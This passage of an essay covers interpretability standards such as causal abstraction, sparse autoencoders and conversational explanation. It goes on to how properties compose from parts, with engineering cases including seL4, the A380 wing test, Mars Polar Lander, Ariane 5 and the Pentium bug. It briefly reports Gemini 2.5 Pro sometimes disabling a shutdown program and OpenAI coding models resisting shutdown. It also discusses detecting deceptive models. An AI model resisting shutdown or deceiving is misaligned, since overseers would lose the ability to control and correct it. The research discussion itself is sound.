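She has to choose numbers for which the two theories predict different results. If she had used 4, 5, 6 instead of 4, 5, 9, both would have predicted 12. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network and the simpler model agree. This is one way to test for the matching intermediate steps that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require.

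A real network may spread s across hundreds of neurons, so researchers often need a mapping more complicated than one neuron per step. But in 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions researchers can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, this is because a layer's activity is usually different for every input, so a complicated mapping can work like a lookup table. It can convert the activity into the original numbers, calculate a + b, and convert the answer back into activity that makes the network give the right output. The mapping has then done the arithmetic, so the agreement is no evidence of how the network adds. Sutter and colleagues also got perfect agreement from language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

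One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as directions in the network's activity. Researchers then need independent evidence that the network stores the relevant information in that form. They can also try the same procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence for the interpretation.

A perfect causal abstraction would justify a lot of trust. If the simpler model agreed with the network on every input, people could study the simpler model instead, and anything they proved about its outputs would also be true of the network's. But experiments cover only a sample of inputs. If the two agree 98% of the time, something the simpler model leaves out affects the network's answer in the other 2%. A hospital might accept that level of agreement for a narrow task where errors do little harm, but it would be weak evidence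 that the network never behaves in a certain way.

### Judging a method by its usefulness

Researchers who use causal abstraction ask whether an explanation is true. In late 2025, Nanda's team announced that it would also ask what an explanation was useful for. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but it now planned to work on specific safety problems using whatever method worked.

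The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent most of 2024 on them, and at first tried to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year. The autoencoders became more accurate, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful.

The researchers learned more once they set themselves proxy tasks, which they can measure today and expect to indicate progress toward a goal they can't test yet, such as catching deception in a future model. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model, and in the work on Sonnet 4.5 they did no better than simple steering.

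Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, they helped people discover that a model has features for whether it has information about the person or thing in a question. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for exploring, but that simpler tools are usually better for detecting or changing a concept already identified. This is a reason to spend less effort on autoencoders, but it isn't evidence that networks have no understandable parts, since a tool can find real parts and still do worse than a simpler one on a particular task.

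Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown did, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation for Gemini may not hold for every model.

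Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try hard to improve it, so a proxy can drift from the goal it stands for. A lie detector might get a perfect score by flagging when a model writes that it is about to lie, and then miss the lies of a model that doesn't write down its plans. Nanda's team accepts this risk and advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could fail, and to replace it when it does.

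That is good advice, but researchers can notice drift only if they have other evidence about the goal. They can get it by holding back a few tasks until the end, so that nobody adjusts the method to suit them, or by planting faults in a model, as in the exercise Amodei described. But in one such exercise, the investigators could search training data that contained some obviously suspicious documents, and they might not have such clues to a fault that nobody had planted.

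A method can also succeed at its task without anyone understanding why it works. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, separates epistemic rigour, which produces scientific understanding, from operational rigour, which makes systems perform reliably. He thinks modern AI has much more of the operational kind. Researchers who judge their work by proxy tasks could easily make this imbalance worse. But a proxy task can also test understanding, if researchers use an explanation to predict the effect of a change to the model and then make the change. Without such tests, success on a proxy task justifies using the method on similar problems, but its users are relying on it because it has worked so far, as Feynman warned against.

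### Explanation as a conversation

Nanda also co-wrote *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which proposes getting explanations from the model itself. It imagines a conversation in which the model, like a good teacher, works out what a user already knows, where she is confused, and what would help her understand the model better. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some concepts extracted from AlphaZero. A version that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, and choose puzzles to suit her.

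To measure success, Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the user can predict the model. After a conversation about how it rates answers, she could guess which new answers it will rate highly. If researchers can't check her guesses directly, they can see whether the conversation helped her with a task, such as winning more chess games or finding faults in a model faster. Both tests are hard to repeat because no two people have the same conversation. Researchers could save money by using other language models in place of users, but they would still need to try the method on people.

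Good predictions would show that the user has learned something about the model's behaviour, but not that the model's description of its inner workings was true.

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that people already trust each other in roughly this way. We ask a colleague for her reasons, try out different assumptions, and point out when she contradicts something she said earlier. If her answers hold up over time, we come to trust her without inspecting her neurons. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems in the same way, both before release and throughout their use.

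They acknowledge that a language model may produce a convincing justification that has no reliable connection with the process behind its original answer, but reply that people do this too. Psychologists have found that we often invent plausible reasons for our choices afterwards without knowing it. On this view, people still trust each other because they test such reasons rather than taking them at face value.

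That makes people and models look more alike, but it doesn't make either one's account of itself more accurate. Suppose the network that adds three numbers could describe its method and said it had added a and b first. If it would have said the same after adding b and c first, its answer, however fluent, is no evidence of its method. This applies Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust to an explanation. Testing the network on more sums wouldn't help, because both methods always give the same total, but the researcher who changed the neuron's output could tell the methods apart.

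An answer is better evidence when it implies something that people can check in another way. If a lending system gives low income as its reason for refusing a loan, the bank can raise the income on the application, leave everything else alone, and run the system again. If the system still refuses, the reason it gave was wrong or incomplete. A bank that did this for many applications could learn a lot about when to rely on the system's reasons, and its trust would be based on their record rather than on how convincing they sounded.

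We also have reasons to trust people that may not apply when we talk with a model. Chater and Myers point out that we can assume other people have goals and experiences roughly like our own. People also usually have something to lose if others catch them lying. Chater and Myers acknowledge that a system could pass every consistency check while trying to deceive us.

Kim and colleagues therefore think conversation is a poor way to look for deception when the stakes are high, and would rather researchers examined the network directly. But they also suggest combining the two by talking to a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. If the model tells researchers that a component has nothing to do with its refusals, but the refusals stop when they switch that component off, they have good evidence that the statement was false.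 It may not have been a lie, because models, as Kim and colleagues admit, know little about why they behave as they do.

They also expect a deceptive model to have trouble staying consistent through a long conversation. People often do because they forget what they said, but a model that has the whole conversation in front of it may have less trouble. Researchers could ask several copies of the model the same questions in separate new conversations, but copies with the same weights might all give the same false answers.

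### The standards compared

Developers can apply more than one of these standards to the same model. For instance, the work on Sonnet 4.5 met the standard of usefulness by finding a direction for a trait.

| Standard | What counts as success | How people can measure it | What trust it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation at the right level | A general account without irrelevant detail | Check its predictions on new cases | Reliance while its assumptions hold |
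| Representation engineering | A direction that tracks a trait and can change it | Score new prompts, then add or subtract the direction | Watching for a known problem, or correcting a misleading test |
| Coordinated investigation | An account of how components produce a behaviour together | Combine several kinds of evidence and rebuild a component by hand | Predictions about new inputs that involve those components |
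| Causal abstraction | A simpler model that responds to changes as the network does | Count agreements, using only simple mappings | Use of the simpler model as a guide on inputs like those tested |
| Usefulness | Progress on a real safety problem | Compare methods on proxy tasks, and keep some tasks aside | Use of the method on similar problems |
| Conversation | A user who understands the model better | See whether she can predict the model or do a task better | Everyday work with a cooperative model |

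## When a property of the parts carries over to the whole

The transistor argument is about understanding, but a hospital usually cares about narrower properties, such as whether a machine will break down or leak a patient's records. These properties don't all carry over from the parts to the whole in the same way, so the composition rule, the third premise of the four-premise argument, needs checking separately for each one.

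### Multiplying reliabilities

Engineers have a good rule for breakdowns. Suppose a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts, and each part has a 0.9999 chance of lasting the year. If the parts fail independently, so that one failure makes no other failure more or less likely, the chances multiply:

0.9999 × 0.9999 × … = 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The machine has nearly a 10% chance of breaking down within the year, although each part has only a 0.01% chance. An engineer who wants a 99% chance that the machine will last the year can work backwards from the same rule to find that she needs parts that fail a tenth as often.

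The rule fails if the parts share a cause of failure. Suppose nothing harms these parts except a power surge, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and destroys all of them at once. Each part is as reliable as before, but the whole machine now has a 0.9999 chance of lasting the year. The rule's answer of 0.905 is too low, so it errs on the side of caution.

The same mistake is dangerous with backups. Suppose a hospital connects a patient to two pumps, either of which would be enough, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an operation. If they fail independently, both will fail in one operation in a million. But if they share a power supply that fails in one operation in 10,000, both will stop at least that often, a hundred times the calculated rate. A third pump on the same supply would hardly help. The hospital could measure each pump's failure rate perfectly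 and still miss the problem, because those rates don't show how the pumps are connected.

### When the whole is only a sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, asks when a whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He gives four conditions that a property of the whole has to meet:

1. Swapping parts around, or exchanging them for similar ones, makes no difference.
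2. Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
3. Taking the system apart and reassembling it differently makes no difference.
4. The parts neither boost nor inhibit one another's contributions.

The mass of a bag of coins meets all four for any practical purpose. Even mass is only approximately a sum, though. A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately, because they gave off energy when they bound together.

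Amplifier gain is a more instructive example. If one amplifier doubles a voltage and another multiplies it by ten, a chain of the two multiplies it by 20, whichever comes first. Engineers often measure gain in decibels, which turn multiplication into addition. On that scale, gains add as masses do, so the chain's gain is 6 + 20 = 26 decibels.

But every real amplifier has a maximum output. Suppose the doubling amplifier's is 5 volts, the other's is 50 volts, and the input is 1 volt. If the doubling amplifier comes first, the signal rises to 2 volts and then 20. If it comes second, it receives 10 volts but can produce only 5 instead of 20, so the order of the parts now makes a large difference. Wiring the amplifiers side by side and adding their outputs would change the result even for a faint signal, to 12 times the input instead of 20.

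An engineer who tested the chain only with a 0.1-volt signal would get 2 volts in either order, and might conclude that the order never matters. Wimsatt warns that "we are easily fooled" in this way, because approximations and convenient test conditions can make a property look more like a sum than it is.

A property that fails these conditions can still have a composition rule. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, which someone can make by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a voltage source. No part oscillates alone. But if the resistance is small, a simple formula gives the frequency:

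frequency ≈ 1 / (2π√(LC))

L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. An engineer can measure both before building the circuit. With a coil of 1 millihenry and a capacitor of 1 microfarad, the circuit oscillates about 5,000 times a second. An earlier article, Wimsatt's *Aggregativity*, treats emergence as the failure of one or more of the four conditions, and notes that most scientists' use of the word is compatible with explaining the whole from its parts. By Wimsatt's count, eight of the ten examples in the 2006 article depend on how the parts are organised, yet scientists could in principle explain all ten from the parts and their interactions.

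### Parts that mostly keep to themselves

Wimsatt uses the biologist Richard Levins's 1970 distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, people can learn everything they need to know about each part by studying it alone, because the parts alter the signal but not how the other parts respond. In an evolved system, the parts developed together and "are not even obviously separable". Feynman's method of testing bearings before engines suits a composed system. A trained network looks more like an evolved one, since training adjusted all its weights together.

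The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon was more hopeful about evolved systems. In 1962 he argued that many are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions within each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts. He compared them to a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every 5 minutes, and a difference between two rooms halves every 10 hours. After an hour, 1/4,096 of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with about 93% of the difference between the rooms.

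An engineer can therefore give each room a single temperature and predict how the building will cool overnight without tracking every cubicle, and she can estimate the prediction's error. The prediction is reliable only while the rooms stay well insulated from each other. If someone props the doors open, the rooms are no longer nearly separate.

Simon thought evolution would favour systems like this, because a complex thing is much easier to build from sub-assemblies that stay intact when the work is interrupted. His argument is a good reason to look for nearly separate parts but a poor reason to assume they exist. Wimsatt describes how biologists once modelled group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a group survive. They started from genes and individual organisms and made simplifications that were reasonable at that level. One of these amounted to assuming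 that groups didn't exist, so the models showed that group selection had no significant effect. Wimsatt recommends repeatedly moving between levels to check that a model of the parts hasn't left out something that matters to the whole.

### A new road that slows everyone down

Adding a good part to a system can make the system worse. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess found an example in 1968.

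Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another each morning, and there are two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes (number of drivers ÷ 100) minutes, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic, some of its drivers would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 drivers, and everyone's journey takes

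2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

The council now builds a link between the two routes at their midpoints. It is so short and fast that it takes no time at all, and it lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to try this gets to work in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others copy her. In the end all 4,000 do it, and everyone's journey takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

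Nobody can save time by going back, because a driver who returns to either old route swaps a 40-minute narrow road for a 45-minute wide one and takes 85 minutes. Every road works as well as before and the new one is perfect, yet everyone loses 15 minutes a day. Safety engineers have a similar worry about accidents in which no part failed.

But anyone who knew the travel times and the layout, and knew that drivers choose the quickest route, could have calculated the delay before construction began. Braess's paradox is therefore evidence against one rule for inferring the whole from its parts, that better roads make for faster journeys, and not against making such inferences at all.

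The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. If a traffic controller could choose everyone's route, she could send 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, making the average journey about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link existed. The number of drivers matters even more. With 1,000 drivers, the link cuts everyone's journey from 50 minutes to 20, so a trial in light traffic would have made it look like a success. The link does no harm until there are more than 3,000 drivers.

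### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Secrecy is less predictable than travel time when systems are combined. Some computers handle both secret and public messages, and their designers want to be sure that people who see only the public ones can't learn anything about the secret ones. By one definition, a system is secure if its public output never lets an outsider rule out any sequence of secret inputs. The computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two systems that each meet this definition can produce a system that doesn't. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example.

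Machine A receives secret messages and also sends secret messages at unpredictable times. At some point it outputs the public word "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. An outsider who reads "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because the machine could have received three messages and sent none, or received four and sent one. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of outputting it.

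When the two machines are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange five messages and nothing else happens, both output "odd". If A also receives one secret message from outside, it has counted six and outputs "even", while B still outputs "odd". An outsider who sees the outputs differ knows that somebody has sent a secret message. The unpredictable messages hid the count when each machine ran alone, but now both machines count them, so they cancel out when the outputs are compared.

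The leak in this example is very small, but Brackin and colleagues say it isn't hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. A person who examined only A or only B would correctly report nothing wrong, like the inspectors who each watched one logic gate.

B is vulnerable because a secret message can arrive immediately before "stop", which changes B's answer and leaves B no chance to send another message to cover up the change. McCullough defined a stronger property, restrictiveness, that rules this out. A restrictive system must respond to a public input the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. More generally, if two states look the same to an outsider, inputs that look the same must lead to states that still look the same, and any public output possible from one state must be possible from the other.

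Restrictiveness does carry over. McCullough (1990) reports in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Roughly, the proof compares two runs of connected systems A and B that look the same to an outsider. Because A is restrictive, what it sends to B also looks the same in both runs. B receives this as ordinary input, so its states keep looking the same too, and the argument repeats at every step.

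Engineers can also keep a weaker property and restrict the connections. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that a related property, non-interference, carries over if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing B sends can get back to A. That restriction would also fix the example. If B sent its secret messages somewhere other than A, they would change only B's count, and a disagreement between the machines would no longer reveal anything.

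A programmer can even break secrecy by following a secure design correctly. Suppose the design lets A send any number of secret messages, and she builds A so that it never sends any. Then "odd" reveals that an odd number of secret messages came in. McLean (1994) explains why in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. Someone can tell from a recording of a single run whether a pump went too fast, but secrecy also depends on what else the system could have done. When the programmer removes some of those possibilities, she may remove the ones that secrecy depended on.

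### Promises that depend on other parts

Computer scientists have a more general method, called assume–guarantee reasoning, for properties that a single run can show, such as a pump's speed limit. They specify what each part is guaranteed to do, assuming the rest of the system behaves in a certain way, and then check that the guarantees for the other parts satisfy those assumptions.

In the infusion pump, each turn of the roller pushes 0.1 millilitres. Suppose the controller guarantees that it will request at most 60 turns an hour, assuming the nurse enters a rate of 6 millilitres an hour or less. The motor and roller guarantee a flow within 2% of the requested one, assuming the request is for at most 80 turns an hour, so that the tube has time to spring back. Since 60 is below 80, the motor's assumption holds, and the pump can't deliver more than 6.12 millilitres an hour as long as the nurse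 enters 6 or less. That limit on what the nurse enters becomes one of the conditions of use for the whole pump. The maker can later fit a different motor without repeating the rest of the argument, provided the new motor has the same guarantee under the same assumption.

This gets harder when two parts rely on each other. Suppose two programs each guarantee never to send a negative number as long as they never receive one. If both start by sending −1, neither has broken its guarantee, because each received a negative number. Each program needs a slightly stronger guarantee, that it will not send a negative number until after it has received one. Then neither program can be the first to send a negative number, so none is ever sent.

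That repair doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each of two programs is guaranteed to send a signal once it has received one, both can wait forever without violating that guarantee. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a general principle for deciding when the specifications of the parts establish the specification of the whole. McLean points out that it covers only properties of single runs, so engineers can't use it to show that two secure machines will keep information secret when connected.

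### What the seL4 proofs cover

People have taken this kind of reasoning a long way in at least one working system, the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel is the program that has full control of a computer's hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, seL4's developers finished a computer-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification says. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops one program from changing another's data or learning its information without permission. On some processors, the proofs also cover the machine code that runs, so nobody has to trust the software that produced it.

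Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, reports that in June 2026 it proved the correctness, on RISC-V processors, of a version of seL4 that can run safety-critical tasks alongside less important ones. In August it finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

The kernel itself was hard to verify from the bottom up. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. The effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so splitting a specification into ten equal, independent modules would ideally cut the work to a tenth, since 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10. But the functions of a kernel as small as seL4 depend heavily on one another, which prevents most of that reduction.

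Programs that run on top of the kernel are easier to separate. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small modules, many with fewer than 500 lines of code. People can verify these modules one at a time because seL4 enforces the interfaces between them. The kernel isolates the modules roughly as good insulation isolates Simon's rooms, and somebody has proved that the kernel's isolation works.

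seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- The hardware works correctly.
- About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up, are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing. If a program takes longer when it handles a secret, another program may be able to learn something about it by measuring the delay. Heiser adds that the proofs so far apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core.

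These assumptions have mattered in practice. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a critical bug that let a program with enough permissions crash the system. It also affected some verified versions, because the proofs assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and the bug was in that part of the kernel. Later in 2026, the project fixed more problems, some reported by Anthropic, in code that the proofs don't cover.

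This record supports the proofs better than a spotless one would, because the project's own tests and outside auditors were able to find errors in seL4, and found them where the developers had said they might be. It also shows the risk of hearing that a system is "verified" and not asking for the list of assumptions.

The proofs also depend on how people use the kernel. If an engineer gives two programs permission to change each other's data, seL4 will correctly let them do so. An infusion pump running on seL4 would still deliver the wrong dose if its dosing program multiplied by the wrong number. A developer can also prove the dosing program correct, but *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a "long-unbridged" gap between proofs about the kernel and proofs about the programs that use it. Connecting the two requires a suitable formal description of how the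 kernel responds to the programs' requests.

A property of the parts doesn't automatically carry over to the whole. According to the abstract of a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), "local correctness does not translate to system reliability." A property can carry over, but establishing this requires stating the property and what can pass between the parts, then showing that the property survives that kind of connection. Each property needs its own argument, because two machines could keep to any speed limit after being connected and still leak secrets. A claim that a neural network is harmless because its circuits are harmless needs the same kind of argument, and researchers have managed proofs about how the parts combine only for some very small networks.

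## What aircraft, spacecraft and computer chips show

A composition rule helps only if the system meets the conditions that the rule assumes. This is the last premise of the four-premise argument, and engineers have been checking it for much longer than AI researchers have. People who hope to trust neural networks by understanding their parts often cite aircraft and computer chips as proof that the approach works, so this section examines how engineers come to trust those machines.

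### Breaking a wing

Engineers build up the evidence for an aircraft's structure in stages. The FAA's *AC 20-107B* (2009), the American aviation regulator's guidance on composite materials such as carbon fibre, calls this the "building block" approach. Engineers first break small strips of the material, called coupons, then test elements and details, such as a joint or the edge of a hole, then sub-assemblies, such as a wing panel, and finally a whole wing. Coupons are cheap, so engineers break many of them to learn how much the material's strength varies. They also use the results to check a computer model that divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms and pushes on its neighbours.

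The limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect an aircraft's structure to bear in service. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the structure must carry this load without harmful permanent bending. It must also withstand the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds. Nobody can test every combination of loads, so most of the evidence comes from calculation. But the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) accepts computer models of complex modern structures only after full-scale tests have validated them.

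In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of a full-size A380 until one broke. FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target* reports that the wing failed between the two engines at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load, after bending by 7.4 metres. The model had predicted that it would just reach the target of 1.5. Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, said that coming within 3% of the target showed how accurate the model was. That is a fair point, but because the design left no margin, a 3% error was enough to fail the test.

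Airbus didn't break a second wing. Flight International reported that a chief executive of its parent company insisted the test "will not be redone". Airbus used the result to correct its model, assessed the production wings with the corrected model, and added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement. Similarly, the amount of further testing the FAA wants after such a failure depends on how well the engineers understand what happened. Without a model, Airbus would have known that one wing had broken but much less about what to do with the production wings.

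A whole-wing test captures interactions between parts that smaller tests miss. Bending and twisting act together, and load that one part sheds moves to its neighbours, sometimes in directions that nobody applied to the coupons. But the small tests also cover conditions that the whole-wing test leaves out. Testing one wing in ordinary air doesn't show how much wings vary or how years of damp and heat will affect them. Heat and moisture may be worst for one detail and dry cold for another, so engineers test samples in both. Glued joints are especially hard to check because a bad one can pass a load test when it is new and weaken later. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to control the gluing process itself.

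Manufacturers may instead prove a structure's strength by testing alone. But if a flight load has only one path through the structure, they have to apply a higher load, because the metal in the test wing may be unusually strong. For metal structures the FAA suggests 15% more, which raises the ultimate load from 1.5 to 1.725 times the limit load. So a manufacturer who knows less about the parts needs a stronger result from the whole, although someone who thinks a record of behaviour is enough could still accept this arrangement.

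### Safety as a property of the system

A wing mostly just has to bear its load, but many other parts of an aircraft or spacecraft respond to signals from each other, and their interactions can cause an accident even when nothing breaks. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is therefore a property of the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work, summarises her view that accidents rarely come from the failure of a single component and usually involve several unintended events and interactions. If so, making each part more reliable may do little to make the system safer.

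Engineers often divide a system into parts, analyse each one, and combine the results. Leveson's list of what this method assumes appears in *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides:

- Separating the parts doesn't distort what the engineers want to study.
- Each part operates independently.
- Each part acts the same alone as it does in the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or non-linear interactions.
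- Engineers can examine the interactions two at a time.

Two infusion pumps that share a power supply break the second assumption. But breaking an assumption on this list doesn't make a system unpredictable. An autopilot depends on feedback, and engineers can predict its behaviour well because they analyse the feedback loop as a whole. McCullough's restrictive systems also stay secure when messages pass in both directions. The list is most useful as a warning about which interactions need their own analysis.

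Leveson prefers to start from the accident that engineers want to prevent and work down to the parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, accepts that people usually can't predict every way a complex system might have an accident, but argues that they can rule out whole classes of accident. One of its examples is connectors that fit together only in the right way. If a feeding tube can't attach to a line into a vein, the hospital doesn't need to predict whether tiredness, bad lighting or a confusing label might lead a nurse to connect them.

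### The lander that switched off its engines

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA mission managed by the laboratory JPL, reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. To save money, NASA had given it no means of sending data during the descent, so investigators couldn't narrow the possible explanations to one. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless finds "little doubt" about the probable cause.

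The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. Its engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or it might tip over. JPL reconstructed what probably happened:

1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs unfolded. The jolt made at least one sensor briefly signal a touchdown.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it stored the result "touched down" for that leg.
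3. The false signal stopped, but the software never cleared the stored result.
4. About a minute later, 40 metres above the ground, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, so it accepted all three as healthy.
5. It then combined the healthy sensor with the stored result and switched off the engines.
6. The lander fell the remaining distance and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour.

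A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would. A signal of 16 milliseconds would produce them about 60% of the time, depending on when it began. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures. Both times, one leg gave a false signal of at least 25 milliseconds, which was enough by itself to produce two positive readings.

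The sensor behaved as its testers knew it would, and the software met its written requirements. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited using the sensor data before the last few metres of the descent, but that rule was missing from the software requirements. Even the original rule didn't mention false signals, which engineers had seen in a leg test on 16 June 1997, two weeks before a review of the touchdown code. The engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review.

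A test of the assembled lander could have exposed the fault. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but an error in a drawing had led them to wire the sensors incorrectly, so no signals got through. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to check that the sensors worked, but they didn't unfold the legs again. Engineers discovered the fault only after the lander was lost. One of them was testing the next lander when he or she pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

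If we consider only the software, the fourth premise failed, because the software received false signals that its designers had not allowed for. If we consider the whole lander, the same error was a failure of the second premise, because the description of how the legs and software connected left out those signals. A part's conditions of use often depend on what the other parts do, so engineers can't check those conditions by studying that part alone.

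Leveson's approach of starting from the accident would have helped, but only if people had traced its possible causes down to the individual parts. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts had listed a false touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests wrongly reassured them.

### Ariane 5

The loss of Ariane 5, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4, is a clearer example of the fourth premise failing. The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one backup. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the loss to a function that aligned the guidance unit before launch and served no purpose afterwards.

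On Ariane 4, that function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function, but its engineers left it in, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The new rocket built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a number related to that speed passed 32,767, the most its 16 bits could hold.

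The specification required a guidance unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the hardware had broken and the backup would take over. But the backup was running the same software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that the rocket hadn't made, and the rocket broke up.

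The programmers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They believed those three values either had physical limits or a large safety margin. For the speed-related value, that was true on Ariane 4. Nobody checked whether it was also true for Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave the path out of the unit's specification.

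They also replaced the real guidance units with software that imitated them in the full-flight simulations, partly because the units had already passed their own tests. Lions considers the reasons technically valid, but thinks it was risky to assume that a unit was safe for this rocket because it had passed tests on its own or flown on another rocket. After the accident, engineers ran the guidance software in a simulation with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

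Both accidents give some support to bottom-up explanation. Investigators traced each one to particular lines of code, which is roughly what Feynman said engineers could do if they understood the parts. But before the flights, some people knew about the false signals or the new flight path, others knew the code, and nobody had compared the two.

### A division bug in the Pentium

Engineers can also get the first premise wrong, even about a part they have designed completely. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when he noticed that Intel's new Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong. For example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374.

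The chip did long division one digit at a time, as children do, except that it worked in base 4 and used the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It looked up each digit in a table and then calculated

next remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

Later digits can correct for an imprecise choice as long as the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. Suppose the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor. The correct digit is 2, which leaves a next remainder of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times the divisor, within the limit. But five cells in the table held 0 where they should have held 2. With 0, the next remainder is 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 times the divisor, which is too large for later digits to correct.

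Intel estimated that about one random division in 9 billion would give a wrong answer. An engineer who tried a billion random divisions would have had only about a 10% chance of finding the fault. She couldn't have tried every division, because there were about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of numbers to divide, even counting only differences in their digits and not their size.

How often the fault mattered also depended on how people used the chip. Intel said the five faulty cells would affect an ordinary spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often, and estimated that the same cells would affect a user once every 24 days. Intel eventually offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

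A proof can cover every division at once. Someone checks, for each cell the chip can reach, that a remainder within the limit before a step will still be within it afterward. If this is true of every cell, the remainder stays within the limit however many steps the division takes. This check fails at the Pentium's bad cells. Chip makers already knew about such methods but invested much more in them after 1994. For its later Core i7 chips, Intel's engineers spent about 20 person-years on formal verification of the part that carries out instructions, and stopped using conventional coverage tests there.

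Intel could do this because everyone agrees on what division is and its engineers knew what the table was for. Intel still had to make the chips correctly, since a proof about a design doesn't rule out manufacturing defects such as a speck of dust on the silicon.

### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

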